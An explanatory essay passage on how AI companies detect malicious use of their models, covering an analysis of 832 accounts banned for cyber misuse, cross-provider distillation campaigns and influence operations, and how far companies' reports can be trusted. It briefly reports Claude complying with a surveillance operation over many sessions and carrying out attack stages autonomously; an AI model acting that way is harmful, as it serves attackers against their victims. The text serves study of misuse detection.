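A campaign can also use models from several providers. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. In one of its campaigns, Zhipu extracted answers from another US company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them, so Anthropic saw only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform.

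This is a strong reason for companies to share information, and the tip about Kenya shows that sharing can work. They can easily exchange indicators such as web domains and network addresses, which work like signatures in intrusion detection. Sharing a few-shot detector would be harder because a prototype is meaningful only for the encoder that produced it. The companies would have to use the same encoder or give each other their customers' prompts.

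### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found these accounts, but Guru and colleagues don't report how many each found. They matched the accounts' activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

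Two of the signs that security teams usually rely on were only weakly related to the risk score. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. One espionage campaign had the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out many stages of an attack on its own.

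Lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network, was a better sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

These results compare banned accounts only with each other. A security firm that tests its clients' networks may also ask about lateral movement, and the analysis doesn't show how often honest customers do. The findings can therefore help investigators decide which alarms to handle first, but investigators can't use them to estimate a false-alarm rate.

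Episodic training needs a library of past attacks, and Anthropic may already have much of the material for training a few-shot detector on cyber misuse. In the collection, 560 accounts had developed malware and 54 had attempted lateral movement, which is more than enough for a support set and a query set of each. However, accounts that use the same technique may belong to unrelated campaigns. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the collection probably underrepresents the vague cases that are hardest to detect.

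The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this increase. Any count of banned accounts can likewise rise because there is more misuse or because the company finds more of it.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. These cases show that Anthropic can find campaigns, but not what share of them it finds. A provider could roughly estimate the share it misses by checking how many of the campaigns that outsiders reported to it had already triggered its own alarms. Neither of Anthropic's two reports includes such a count.

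Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even a narrow search can therefore return mostly harmless work. This is the closest thing to a false-alarm figure, but it isn't a rate, because Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it searched.

Anthropic also has an interest in how readers interpret these cases. It competes with the Chinese companies it accuses, and its February report uses their campaigns to argue for controls on chip exports. The biology cases in the September report support its rule that it must retain prompts sent to its strongest models. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's claims although nobody can verify them.

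That complaint is partly justified, since outsiders can't inspect the logs. But Anthropic also reports things that make it look bad, including a surveillance case in which Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Outsiders can also check some details. Journalists had described one vendor's surveillance product in 2023, three years before Anthropic found what appeared to be the same vendor using Claude.

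OpenAI's August case also has some outside support. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that researchers whom the supposed think tank listed as affiliated say they were not. Such checks can confirm that an operation existed and was deceptive, but they provide little evidence of how well the company's detection works.

In September 2026, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) backed the general claim about distillation in a joint advisory. The advisory names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok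 as targets, so the problem isn't confined to Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes systems that spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. The agencies probably relied partly on the AI companies' own data, in which case the advisory is not fully independent confirmation. Anthropic mentions that Google also published a threat report on distillation in 2026.

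An access log may also show only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees seem to have written much of the centre's published material without AI. OpenAI's log would contain no trace of that work for a detector to find.

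Readers can rarely calculate from these reports how long detection took. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest observed activity to the first week of July 2026. The report was published on 30 September, and the first alarm could have come at any time in between. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still in progress and before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but MiniMax still obtained far more exchanges than distillation typically needs.
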